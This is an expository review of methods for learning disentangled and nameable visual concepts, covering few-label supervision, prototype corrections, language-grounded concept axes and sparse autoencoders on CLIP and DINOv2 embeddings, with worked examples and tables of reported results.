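In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four datasets using labels for 100 or 1,000 images. A hundred images make up between 0.01% and 0.5% of each dataset (0.02% of 3D Shapes). They argue that a few labels may cost less in practice than video, which takes more computing power to process.

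The researchers first trained models without labels and used the labelled images only to choose the best ones. With 100 labels, two of the three scores they tried were good enough for choosing models. In a second method, they added a term to the training objective that matches one dimension of the code to each labelled factor. In 3D Shapes, for example, size 2 on a scale from 0 to 7 would become a target of 0.29. With this method, the user also knows which dimension represents size, which can't be learned from image pairs whose changes are unknown.

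The table compares the two uses when 100 images have labels. It gives the share of trials in which the best model came from training with labels.

| Labels | Training with labels won |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Grouped into at most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| Noisy, with a 10% chance that each value is random | 67.5% |
| Only two of the factors | 50.0% |

Noisy labels had little effect on model quality in either case. However, the errors were random, so this doesn't show what happens if annotators all make the same mistake, such as calling every orange object red. Locatello and colleagues recommend labelling more factors coarsely instead of fewer factors precisely. An encoder trained on the labelled images alone did worse than models that also used the unlabelled ones.

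Kazhdan and colleagues' models needed far more labels, but their study measured how accurately models predicted concepts, while this one measured how well models separated the factors.

### Correcting concepts through prototypes

A person can also correct the concepts after training. *Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which each category, such as colour or shape, has its own set of learned vectors called prototypes. The encoder compares an image with the prototypes in each category, and the resulting similarities form the code. During training, the model increasingly commits to one prototype per category.

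Training uses pairs of images that share a known factor. If both show blue objects, the model swaps the colour parts of their codes and rebuilds both images. The swap doesn't make the rebuilt images worse if both originals use the same colour prototype, so different shades of blue tend to share a prototype.

Stammer and colleagues tested this on pictures of single flat objects, which came in four shapes, four colours and two sizes. They measured how accurately a decision tree could identify all three properties from the code.

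| Model | Hint | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | None | 89.0% |
| Pair method | Pairs with unknown changes | 63.4% |
| VAE with averaging | Pairs with a known shared factor | 97.3% |
| Prototypes | Pairs with a known shared factor | 99.9% |
| Prototypes after corrections | The same, plus feedback | 100.0% |

The pair method did worse than the β-VAE on this test, although the two were about equal with another simple classifier. The pair method may have done worse because "shared" colours here can be different shades, so a shared factor doesn't always look the same in both images.

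A person looking at the prototypes might find one colour split between two of them, or two shapes sharing one. In two training runs, circles and pentagons shared a prototype. The researchers simulated a user who told the model to use an empty prototype for pentagons, then trained it further with a penalty for not doing so. The simulated user also added a new shape, the half-circle, by choosing an empty prototype for it. During that training, the model had to keep its codes for older images so that it wouldn't forget the existing concepts.

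These corrections can require a lot of information. To separate pentagons from circles, the simulated user identified every pentagon in the training set, which amounts to labelling about a quarter of the images if the shapes are equally common. Because accuracy was already 99.9%, the test doesn't show how much corrections would help a model with serious errors.

### Scenes with several objects

*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, May 2026) uses a few labels on CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with up to ten simple objects. As in *Neural Concept Binder*, each object gets its own slot, but here the slot's code has named parts for position, shape, colour, size and material. For labelled images, an algorithm finds the best match between slots and objects, then training pushes each slot towards its object's labels.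 The table shows how accurately the model identified each property.

| Images with labels | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4% | 21.8% | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| 15% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 97.4% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 91.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% |

One percent is 700 of the 70,000 images, or up to 7,000 labelled objects. Since CLEVR has eight colours and two sizes, guessing would get 12.5% of colours and 50% of sizes right. The model had therefore learned little about colour from 1% of the labels.

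Mistakes are more likely when a rule uses several properties, because the model must get all of them right. If errors in shape and colour are independent, the model trained with 1% of labels gets both right for only about 16% of objects. Tiwari and colleagues gave its output to a program that searches for logical rules. The program found the rule "contains a yellow sphere", but needed labels for about 25% of images to find "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere". It failed to find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" with 25% of images labelled, but found it with 75%.

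They also tested the model on photographs of skin lesions. With 1% of the labels, it was more accurate than DINOv2 on a collection it hadn't trained on (74.7% against 69.5%), but less accurate on the collection it had trained on (65.7% against 81.5%). With 15% or more, DINOv2 was more accurate on both. The model's accuracy on the new collection fell to 64.0% with 15% of the labels, so the result at 1% may depend on how the two collections happen to differ. Each photograph shows a single lesion, so this test provides little evidence of how the model handles scenes with several objects.

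### How hints fail

Pairs can differ in too many factors. Suppose all six factors change, and the values of δ are 18, 14, 12, 8, 6 and 4. The threshold is 11, so the pair method averages the last three dimensions even though they hold real differences. In the 2020 pair study, the method worked better when fewer factors changed. One sign of this problem is that the model reconstructs each image well from its own code but poorly after averaging, when the two reconstructions look too similar. Choosing video frames closer together may reduce the number of changes, but it also makes the remaining changes smaller and more likely to fall below the threshold.

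Hints can also fail to separate two factors. If the floor and wall colours always change together, as they might when a video cuts to another room, a code that mixes the two colours fits the pairs as well as the correct code does. The model can rebuild the averaged pairs perfectly with either code, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. Signs of it are that changing one dimension alters both colours and that retraining from a different random seed gives a different mixture. Adding pairs in which only the floor colour changes would help, as would any combination of pairs that isolates it.

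A third problem is that a hint can be correct but incomplete. An annotator might record that an object moved but miss a change in the lighting. A method that uses this record treats the lighting as shared and averages away the difference. Locatello and colleagues found that incomplete hints made group-based methods much worse, especially on datasets with more factors, whereas complete hints generally helped. If the pair method does better on the same images without the annotations, the annotations are probably missing some of the changes.

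## Using language to choose and name the factors

Image pairs can show a learner which factors are separate but, unlike words, can't show which ones matter to people or what to call them. In the earlier example, a method without labels couldn't distinguish size and brightness from the same two factors rotated by 45 degrees. The question "how bright is the object?" selects the unrotated pair, because English has no everyday word for size minus brightness. Models trained on images with text can now answer such questions for thousands of pictures at little cost. But a word gives only a factor's name and rough value, so another part of the training has to keep shape information out of the part of the code called "colour".

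### Attaching words to a finished code

In *SCAN*, Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues (2017) first trained a β-VAE on unlabelled images, then trained a second VAE that takes words as input and maps them into the same latent space. For each word, the second network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every latent dimension. Dimensions relevant to the word should get a narrow distribution, and the others should match the prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

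Training matches each word with example images and reduces the average KL(q(z | image) ‖ q(z | word)) over those images. If this were the only term in the loss, the word's best mean m would be the average of the images' means μ, and its best variance would be the average of σ² + (μ − m)², where σ² is an image's variance. For example, if three pictures illustrate "cyan wall" and σ is 0.1 throughout, the word's best variance is 0.01 plus the average of (μ − m)² over the three pictures.

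| Dimension | Means in the three pictures | Mean for the word | Standard deviation for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall hue | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| Type of object | −1.2, 0, 1.2 | 0 | 0.98 |

The word therefore specifies the hue of the wall but not the object. To draw a cyan wall, the model samples a code from the word's distribution and passes it to the β-VAE's decoder. If the two distributions in the KL term are reversed, the word's distribution can match just one of the word's examples. The version trained that way drew accurate but repetitive pictures.

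The examples have to vary enough for a word to fix only the relevant dimensions. When the first five pictures of a cyan wall were similar, the word fixed six dimensions. As the pictures became more diverse, this number fell to four and then to two, which represented the wall's hue and brightness.

The main test used computer-drawn rooms containing a hat, ice lolly or suitcase. The model learned 133 of 18,883 possible descriptions from ten images each, then drew pictures for 50 descriptions it hadn't trained on. A classifier rated these pictures 79% accurate, with a colour counted as correct if it was among the classifier's top three guesses. The same method scored between 26% and 42% when attached to more entangled codes. Most of the success therefore depended on factors that the β-VAE had separated before training with words began.

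This is also the method's weakness, since a word can only refer to something the code already contains. On photographs of celebrities, the β-VAE hadn't learned a factor for sideburns, so the method couldn't link that word to anything in the code. *Independent Density Estimation* (2025) continues this approach and likewise assumes a fully disentangled code before it relates words to dimensions.

### Labelling some of the factors with CLIP

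Words can also shape the code during training. Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen (2021), in *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words*, point out that no list of attributes fully describes a photograph of a face. They therefore split the code into the attributes that the user lists, such as hair colour, and a residual code, which holds whatever else the generator needs to rebuild the image. The dimensions of the residual code can stay entangled.

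The user writes a few values for each attribute, such as "blond hair" and "red hair", and CLIP scores how well each training image matches each phrase. The method labels only the best matches, because CLIP is unreliable on borderline cases. It then trains a classifier for each attribute on these labelled images and uses it to label the rest.

Information can leak between the two parts in either direction. If the classifier gives an unlabelled image probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three hair colours, the exact values could carry information about something else, such as lighting. Training therefore penalises the entropy of these probabilities, which is 0.90 nats here but only 0.11 nats for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. To keep hair colour out of the residual code, training adds noise to that code and penalises large values in it.

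On 3D Shapes, Gabbay and colleagues listed the three colours as attributes and left size, shape and viewing angle to the residual code. With 100 labels per colour, their method's mutual information gap for the listed factors was 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.42 for the best competing method. On a collection of toy pictures, their method scored only 0.27. These labels were the true values, so the test shows how well the method can work with few labels but doesn't measure the effect of CLIP's mistakes. CLIP supplied the labels for photographs of faces, animals and cars, but nobody has the true factor values for those photographs to compare with.

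### A dimension for every word

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval-Based Disentangled Representation Learning with Natural Language Supervision*, replace the short list of attributes with the vocabulary of the language model BERT. Their representation has 29,522 dimensions, one for each vocabulary entry. A picture of a cat lying on a book should have high values for "cat" and "book" and low values for most other words.

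Their model learns from 15 million images with captions. One network gives the image a weight for each word in the vocabulary, and another does the same for the caption. The model computes their similarity by multiplying the two weights for each word and adding the products. Training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. This training alone wouldn't tie each dimension to its word, because reordering both sets of weights in the same way leaves every similarity unchanged.

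The method therefore also compares the image with a list that has a 1 for each word in the caption and a 0 for every other word. If an image has weights of 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "book" and 0.1 for "dog", the words "cat" and "book" score 3.5, while "dog" and "book" score 1.5. The word "cat" can raise a caption's score only through the dimension assigned to it.

In a human evaluation, participants judged that the words with the highest weights described the image satisfactorily in 92% of cases, compared with 85% for captions from BLIP, a captioning model. Making the dimensions readable didn't reduce accuracy. The model identified 38.7% of ImageNet pictures without training on their labels, compared with 32.4% for a similar model without readable dimensions.

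Captions leave out much of what an image shows. When Zhou and colleagues searched for images using only the words in a caption, the right image came first 11.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% when the model could add related words. Rare words also get little training, so their weights can stay high by chance, and the method has to add these words to mismatched pairs to prevent this.

Every dimension of this code has a name, but the code isn't disentangled in the sense used so far. The values for "cat", "kitten" and "furry" tend to rise together, so a person can't sensibly change one alone. Other methods get a similar list of words by decomposing the codes of an existing CLIP model instead of training a new one.

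### One encoder for each named axis

A word is often too coarse for the value of a factor. "Blue" covers many shades, and few people could describe a particular painting style precisely. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Informed Visual Concept Learning*, use words to name the factors, which they call concept axes, but let the values vary continuously. Training works as follows:

1. The user names two or three axes for a collection of images, such as category, colour and material for furniture.
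2. A separate encoder for each axis reads CLIP's features of the image and outputs a vector of the same length as a word's vector in a text-to-image generator.
3. The method inserts these vectors into a sentence, "a photo of … with … color and … material", in place of the missing words.
4. DeepFloyd, a pretrained text-to-image generator, uses the sentence to predict the noise in a noisy copy of the image. The prediction error trains the encoders, while the generator stays fixed.
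5. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, answers one question for each axis, such as "what is the color of the object in the image". A second loss pulls each encoder's vector towards the vector for BLIP-2's answer, which serves as an anchor.

Without the anchors, the category vector for a picture of red berries also encoded the colour red, so combining it with an orange colour vector didn't produce orange berries. The generator can draw red berries whether the redness is in the category vector or the colour vector, so the prediction error is nearly the same either way.

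The anchor loss has a weight of only 0.001, or 0.0001 for category. A simplified case shows why such a small weight can be enough. If the prediction error for a colour value e grows as a(e − 0.6)², and the anchor for "blue" adds λ(e − 1)², their sum is smallest when e is (0.6a + λ)/(a + λ). When λ is a tenth of a, this is about 0.64, which preserves the shade. When λ is ten times a, it is about 0.96, and all blue objects get nearly the same value. If the prediction error doesn't depend on e, a is 0 and even a tiny λ moves e to 1. A light anchor can therefore determine where a colour is encoded without erasing its shade.

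Lee and colleagues trained the encoders on five small collections of generated images, averaging 669 images each. They tested whether changing an object's category or colour left the other unchanged. In the table, the CLIP score measures how well the edited picture matches a description of the intended result. The last two columns show rankings by 20 people, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | CLIP score, new category | CLIP score, new colour | People, new category | People, new colour |
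|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix (text-guided editing) | 0.267 | 0.270 | 0.233 | 0.648 |
| BLIP-2's words alone | 0.313 | 0.287 | 0.448 | 0.379 |
| Axis encoders | 0.308 | 0.302 | 0.968 | 0.840 |
| Axis encoders without anchors | 0.268 | 0.263 | – | – |

For a new category, BLIP-2's words alone scored slightly higher than the encoders on CLIP but did much worse in human evaluation. People had been asked to judge the exact shade, which a description like "blue" doesn't capture. CLIP scores can therefore miss the detail that continuous vectors are meant to preserve.

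The encoders were less reliable for values they hadn't seen in training. Fine-tuning them on a single new image for about 600 steps helped. The anchors were switched off during fine-tuning so that the coarse words didn't override the detail.

### Letting a model list the axes

Naming the axes in advance works for a collection of fruit, but a frog, a padlock and a grand piano have few interesting axes in common. A separate encoder for every possible axis would also make the model very large. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Language-Grounded Visual Concept Learning* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to choose the axes for each image and a single encoder for all of them.

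The vision-language model, InternVL, receives the image and a prompt to list every visible attribute in enough detail to reconstruct the picture. The prompt shows how specific the axes should be with one sample answer for a human face, which has entries such as "hair color: black" and "expression: smiling". For animals, InternVL lists axes that aren't in the sample, such as breed and eye colour. The axes and their number vary from image to image.

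The encoder takes the name of each axis and DINOv2's features of the image. It starts from the text vector for the name, such as "fur color", and repeatedly updates it with information from the relevant parts of the image. The same network can therefore handle a new axis given only its name. As in Lee's method, a pretrained text-to-image generator, here a version of Stable Diffusion, draws images from the resulting vectors without further training.

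To separate the axes, training swaps them between images. For example, if two cats have the descriptions below, the method swaps their fur-colour vectors.

| Axis | First cat | Second cat | First cat after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur colour | brown | white | white |
| Eye colour | green | blue | green |
| Background | grass | sofa | grass |

The generator draws the first cat with its new fur vector. A fixed copy of the encoder encodes this drawing, and a small network uses the result to predict the description for each axis. The loss compares these predictions with the last column. If the fur vector also carried eye colour, the drawing would have blue eyes and the eye-colour prediction would be wrong. Training then adjusts the encoder so that its fur vectors carry less information about eyes. The compositional mixing method described earlier had no descriptions to check its pictures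 against.

The small network also helps preserve detail. The network only needs to extract "white" from the fur vector, so the vector can also hold the exact shade and pattern. When Jung and colleagues removed the network and pulled the vectors directly towards the words, the CLIP score on faces fell from 0.239 to 0.211. When they kept the network but removed the swaps, the score was 0.229.

They tested the method on about 28,000 training images from 20 ImageNet classes, on CelebA-HQ faces, and on photographs of dogs and cats. Each test transferred one attribute from a source image to a target image. The table compares the results with those of the best rival on each score. By CLIP score, the best rival was DDPM-Inversion, a text-guided editing method, on ImageNet and Lee's method on the other collections. By people's rankings, it was DDPM-Inversion on every collection.

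| Images | CLIP score, best rival | CLIP score, new method | People, best rival | People, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ImageNet classes | 0.243 | 0.251 | – | – |
| CelebA-HQ faces | 0.226 | 0.239 | 0.528 | 0.636 |
| Dogs | 0.270 | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.589 |
| Cats | 0.268 | 0.271 | 0.584 | 0.623 |

The CLIP differences are small, particularly for dogs and cats, and the researchers didn't repeat the training because of its cost, so it is unknown how much the scores vary between runs. Replacing DINOv2 with CLIP as the image encoder lowered the score on faces to 0.220, a larger drop than the method's lead over its best rival. The human rankings are stronger evidence, but they come from only ten people per collection. They also cover only faces, dogs and cats, where the photographs share a simple layout that makes the axes easier to compare.

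All these scores measure editing, not whether the method recovers known factors. InternVL wrote both the training descriptions and the ones that define a correct edit in the CLIP test. If it consistently calls beige fur "white", the encoder can learn the mistake and still score well. SCAN and Gabbay's method were tested on known factors, but their words or labels in those tests came from the true values. Running Jung's method on 3D Shapes, with InternVL choosing the axes, would show how well its vectors match the renderer's six settings.

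The swaps can detect leakage only on axes that InternVL lists. If it never lists a cat's whisker length, the fur vector can encode that length without penalty. Randomly deleting 10% or 20% of the listed axes had little effect on the scores, but Jung and colleagues suggest that an axis missing for one image will usually appear for others. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of an axis that InternVL never lists. They acknowledge that the method can't guarantee finding every factor.

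Words can also make image pairs more informative. In *Omni-Attribute* (Chen, Siarohin and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model lists what two images have in common and how they differ. The encoder receives an image and the name of an attribute. One loss trains the vectors for one image's shared attributes to help reconstruct the other image, and a second pushes apart the vectors for attributes that differ. If the list omitted any shared attribute, the encoder tended to copy the whole image into its vectors. This is again the problem of incomplete hints, except that here a model provides them. The tests cover image search, transferring attributes and combining them, but not known factors.

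### Finding concepts first and naming them later

A text-to-image generator can also help to find concepts without a list of words. Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Compositional Concepts Discovery with Text-to-Image Generative Models*, start with a few random vectors in the space where Stable Diffusion represents words. All the images share these vectors, and each image has its own weights, which sum to 1. To remove noise from an image, the generator combines its predictions as

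ε(x) + Σₖ wₖ (ε(x | cₖ) − ε(x)),

where ε(x) is the noise it predicts without any text, ε(x | cₖ) is its prediction when given vector cₖ, and wₖ is that vector's weight for the image. Training leaves the generator alone and adjusts the vectors and weights to predict the noise better. If nearly all of an image's weight is on one vector, that vector acts like a category. If several vectors share the weight, they can represent different aspects of a scene.

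From 25 photographs of kitchens, the method found vectors that produced images of kitchen islands, cookers and a type of lighting. The researchers looked at these images and named each vector by hand. The vectors are in the space of words, but they don't have to match actual words.

They tested the method on four sets of 25 ImageNet photographs, each set containing five classes. A classifier recognised one of the right classes with high confidence in 55.7% of the pictures generated from the learned vectors, compared with 51.4% for a method that first grouped the photographs using CLIP. The weights also served as codes for new photographs. A simple classifier identified the class from these codes 62.75% of the time, but clustering CLIP's own codes reached 73.5%.

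These tests measure how well the vectors match whole classes, so they provide little evidence about whether the vectors separate colour from shape within a class. The user still has to choose the number of vectors, and different viewers might give the same vector different names. The method is most useful when nobody knows which concepts to ask for.

### Factors that have no word

A vision-language model can miss a factor even if its internal numbers contain it. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models a marked point on an object and asked them to pick the matching point in a second picture from four choices. Some points had common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others didn't, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly for 65.3% of the named points and 47.9% of the unnamed ones. Comparing the model's internal numbers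 directly raised these scores to 68.6% and 61.6%, so much of the detail missing from its answers was present inside the model.

When answering directly, the same model correctly matched simple drawings of familiar shapes, such as stars, 99.7% of the time, but matched random squiggles only 57.1% of the time. Asking it to reason in words first lowered the score for squiggles to 37.7%. Teaching models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap, and training them directly on the matching task worked even better. A builder can therefore sometimes supply a missing word, but only after noticing that the factor exists.

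Models can also struggle to work out which factor matters. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, show a model one picture of an invented concept and several that aren't examples. If all the pictures have the same texture and pattern but only the first has the shape of a cat, the shape must define the concept. The model then decides which new pictures fit. Even when told that the answer was a shape, a texture or a pattern, the open models scored between 0.505 and 0.671, where guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.904 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.886, but both benefited substantially from being told this.

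The low scores suggest that a builder who knows which kinds of factor matter should specify them rather than rely on the model to infer them. InternVL's lists may still be useful, because this task is harder than listing what is visible in one image.

### Words that carry other factors

Lee's and Jung's methods both rely on words being disentangled already, so that "red" refers only to colour, but a model's vectors for words are less cleanly separated. *Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2026) reports that encoding an object and its attributes in a single sentence typically produces highly entangled representations. Its method encodes each attribute separately but keeps the object's name attached, because the meaning of an attribute depends on the object. Red hair, for instance, is usually closer to orange than a red car is. A single anchor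 for "red" pulls both towards the same point. Using separate anchors for "red hair" and "red car" allows for the difference, but the colour vector then also contains information about the object.

Words can also carry social judgements. When SCAN learned the 40 attributes in a celebrity dataset, it associated "attractive" with young white women, and less with men, especially older men with darker skin. Although the label is a familiar word, the code learned the annotators' pattern of using it. Gabbay and colleagues warn that CLIP has similar biases from the images and text it was trained on. The sample answer in Jung's prompt lists "gender: female" among a face's visible attributes, which encourages the model to report a guess from someone's appearance as a fact about the picture.

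A vision-language model can also make the same labelling mistake in thousands of images. A person can look for such mistakes by checking a sample of its answers. If an error affects 5% of the images, a random sample of 100 answers has a 99.4% chance of including at least one case. To find a factor that the model never lists, a person has to look at the images themselves.

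## Extracting concepts from pretrained vision models

Most of the methods described so far train an encoder to produce a readable code. CLIP and DINOv2 already turn ordinary photographs into codes, or embeddings, that are good enough for classification and search but aren't readable. Researchers can leave such a model unchanged and train a much smaller one to rewrite its embeddings as lists of concepts, as DisParQ does for parts of objects. This means looking for recognisable directions in the space the large model has learned, rather than for factors in pixels. The rewritten code can't recover information that is missing from the original embedding.

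### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describes each embedding with a few active entries from a long dictionary. Every entry is a direction in the embedding space. For an embedding x, an SAE computes

z = TopK(Wᵀ(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b.

W holds the encoder's weights, the columns of D are the dictionary entries, and b is a learned offset. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives each entry a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, D and b to reduce the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖².

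Suppose an embedding is (2.5, 1.5, 0.6), the offset is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the dictionary has five entries. Subtracting the offset leaves (2.0, 1.0, 0.1). To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder here uses the same directions as the decoder, so an entry's score is the dot product of its direction and (2.0, 1.0, 0.1).

| Entry | Direction | Score | After keeping the top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
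| Grass | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Car | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Snow | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.12 | 0 |
| Water | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −0.68 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2.0 times the dog direction, 1.0 times the grass direction and the offset, which gives (2.5, 1.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.01. The names "dog" and "grass" are only for illustration, since training finds directions without naming them.

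At most three directions in this space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the five overlap. A picture with snow but no car would still give the car entry a score of 0.8. Keeping only the highest score removes this false match. If many concepts were active at once, the false matches would add up and the SAE couldn't separate them from real ones. Superposition is the idea that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which works as long as few of the concepts occur together.

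With k = 2, the SAE would have kept the false car. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) applies a variant called BatchTopK to CLIP. It keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n embeddings, so a simple picture can use fewer entries than a crowded one. The paper's dictionaries have 32 entries for every number in the embedding, and k is 30. To keep entries from going unused, as codebook entries can, a second loss trains the highest-scoring unused entries to rebuild what the active ones missed.

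*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that several older methods solve the same problem under different restrictions. For example, k-means clustering allows only one active entry per embedding, and principal component analysis requires all directions to be at right angles. On four large vision models, SAEs rebuilt the embeddings more accurately than two older sparse methods with the same number of active entries.

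### Few factors or many concepts

A VAE suits images with a few factors that are present in every image. Every picture in 3D Shapes has a floor colour and an object size, so each can have a dimension that is always meaningful. But almost any concept is absent from most photographs. Few contain a saddle, for example, so a continuous dimension for saddles would nearly always be at zero. An SAE is designed for this case, where there are many concepts and only a few are active at a time.

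An ideal SAE for 3D Shapes would produce a code resembling the 57 yes-or-no questions described earlier, with one entry for each factor value and six entries active for each picture. The code would not show that "red floor" and "green floor" are values of the same factor. A continuous factor such as viewing angle would need many entries. SAEs therefore tend to extract values and categories instead of factors.

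Sparsity helps with the rotation problem from the impossibility theorem. If dogs and grass usually occur separately, the correct dictionary needs only one active entry for a picture of either, while a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two. But sparsity is only an inductive bias. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, stress that many dictionaries can rebuild the same embeddings equally well, and that the reconstruction error doesn't show which one is meaningful. They suggest checking whether a few SAE entries together can reproduce concepts that people have labelled.

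### How dictionaries go wrong

The preference for few active entries can distort concepts. Suppose that, after subtracting the offset, most dogs have the embedding (1, 0), while huskies have (1, 1) because of their markings. A dictionary with separate entries for "dog" and "husky markings" needs two active entries for a husky. If the second entry points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, that entry alone can rebuild the husky with a strength of 1.41. The "dog" entry then responds to every dog except huskies. Someone who used it to search for dogs would miss the huskies, and the other results wouldn't reveal the gap.

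If every breed gets its own entry in this way, the dictionary may have no entry for dogs in general, and the concept is split. Splitting is more likely in a large dictionary, and Ro and colleagues note that entries become more fine-grained as dictionaries grow. The right level of detail depends on the use. Separate entries for breeds may help a classifier, but someone who wants to remove all dogs from a description has to find dozens of entries.

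The same arithmetic can merge concepts that occur together. If (1, 0) is a cow, (0, 1) is a field, and cows nearly always stand in fields, one entry along (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild both. For a cow on a beach, the closest match along this entry is (0.5, 0.5), or half a cow and half a field. Encoding small patches of the image separately helps, because a patch from the cow's flank contains no grass. But this only partly solves the problem, because a transformer mixes information from the whole image into each patch's embedding.

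Ro and colleagues measure this mixing by cropping an image twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch. Where the crops overlap, the pixels are identical and only the context differs. Some entries respond at the same places in both crops, which suggests they depend on local detail, while the responses of others move unpredictably. An entry named "dog" could be either kind, responding to fur or to evidence from the whole animal.

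Different training runs can also produce different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed, and paired the entries from different runs as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was only about 0.5. The second most important concept for recognising rabbits in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its closest match in another. Fel and colleagues interpret the average to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear in a rerun, but it could also be 0.5 if every entry had changed partially.

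Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires each dictionary entry to be at or near a weighted average of real embeddings. Dictionaries from different runs were then much more similar. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that all the archetypal runs started from the same dictionary, while the ordinary ones started from random directions. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2 embeddings of rabbit photographs. In the table, distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity, and an R² of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

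| Dictionary | Start | Distance between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Different | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal | Same | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary | Same | 0.068 | 0.570 |

When runs shared a starting point, ordinary dictionaries ended up more alike than archetypal ones. In a separate test on a language model, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal runs different starting points too, and those dictionaries grew alike more slowly than ordinary ones. The tests cover only one class of images and one layer of one language model, but they undermine the original evidence for the remedy. Fixing the starting point makes a dictionary reproducible but doesn't show that its entries are the right ones, because agreement between runs is evidence about the data only if the runs could have disagreed.

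### Learning the dictionary first and naming it later

*CFM*, a concept model that Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues presented at the ECCV conference in September 2026, addresses several of these failures. They train an SAE on CLIP's embeddings of image patches, after smoothing the embeddings so that patches from similar regions have similar ones. The dictionary has 8,192 entries, and on average 12 are active per patch. Training uses 12 million web images and no concept labels.

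The SAE is of a type called Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls. Its loss adds up several reconstruction errors,

Σⱼ ‖x − x̂(lⱼ)‖²,

where x̂(lⱼ) is the reconstruction from the first lⱼ entries alone. In the husky example, suppose that the first group contains only "dog". That entry has to respond to huskies as well, because nothing else in the group can rebuild them. A later entry can then add the markings. This discourages gaps in general concepts, at the cost of a second active entry.

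The method then looks for pairs of entries where one is active in nearly every patch that activates the other. The first becomes the parent and the second its child, as with "turtle" and "turtle shell". Using patches matters here too, because with whole images "field" could become the parent of "cow".

The method names each entry with the word or phrase whose CLIP text vector is closest to the entry's direction. A child entry may represent only what distinguishes it from its parent, so the method first adds the parent's direction to the child's. Otherwise, the direction for a leatherback turtle's distinctive features might be closest to "leather".

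| Task | CLIP baseline | CFM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy of a trained classifier | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| Places365 (scenes), accuracy of a trained classifier | 55.1% | 55.4% |
| Labelling image regions with words, average overlap | 41.4% | 41.3% |

The last row, an average of eight tests on the rebuilt embeddings, shows that the SAE keeps nearly all the information that links patches to words. The code is sparse for each patch but not necessarily for the whole image. With 196 patches, the standard number for this CLIP model, an image can activate hundreds of different entries. Doubling the dictionary to about 16,000 entries didn't improve ImageNet accuracy, and it lowered a score for how consistently each entry marks similar regions from 0.465 to 0.418.

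The names and relations are less reliable than the reconstruction. Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that naming needs improvement. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) warn that methods that name dictionary entries from whole images can label an entry for licence plates "car". They train one SAE on patches and another on whole images, then learn a sparse set of links between the two dictionaries. On images with annotated parts, these links recovered which parts belong to which kind of object with an F1 score of 0.893 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.714 for a co-occurrence rule like CFM's.

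### Rotating instead of adding entries

An SAE has extra entries on the assumption that there are more concepts than dimensions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several concepts even when there are no more concepts than dimensions, because the concepts may lie at right angles to one another but not along the axes. Rotating the embedding would then be enough to separate them, as it was for the unlabelled 3D Shapes code in the first section.

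Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, test this with a method called CEDAR. It learns a rotation U that minimises the average of

‖x − (U⁻¹Πₖ(U(x − b)) + b)‖₁.

Here b is the average embedding, Πₖ keeps the k coordinates furthest from zero, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute errors. Because a rotation can't shrink or stretch the data, the error falls only if U concentrates each embedding in a few coordinates. Training begins with all the coordinates and gradually reduces k to 10, then varies it at random between 1 and 19. Each coordinate gets the name of the closest word in CLIP's text space.

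In the five-entry example, the directions for dog, grass and car are at right angles, so a rotation could give each its own coordinate. Snow would have no coordinate of its own, so it would be represented as −0.36 dog, −0.48 grass and 0.8 car. A coordinate named "dog" can also be strongly negative, and it isn't clear from the name what a negative value means.

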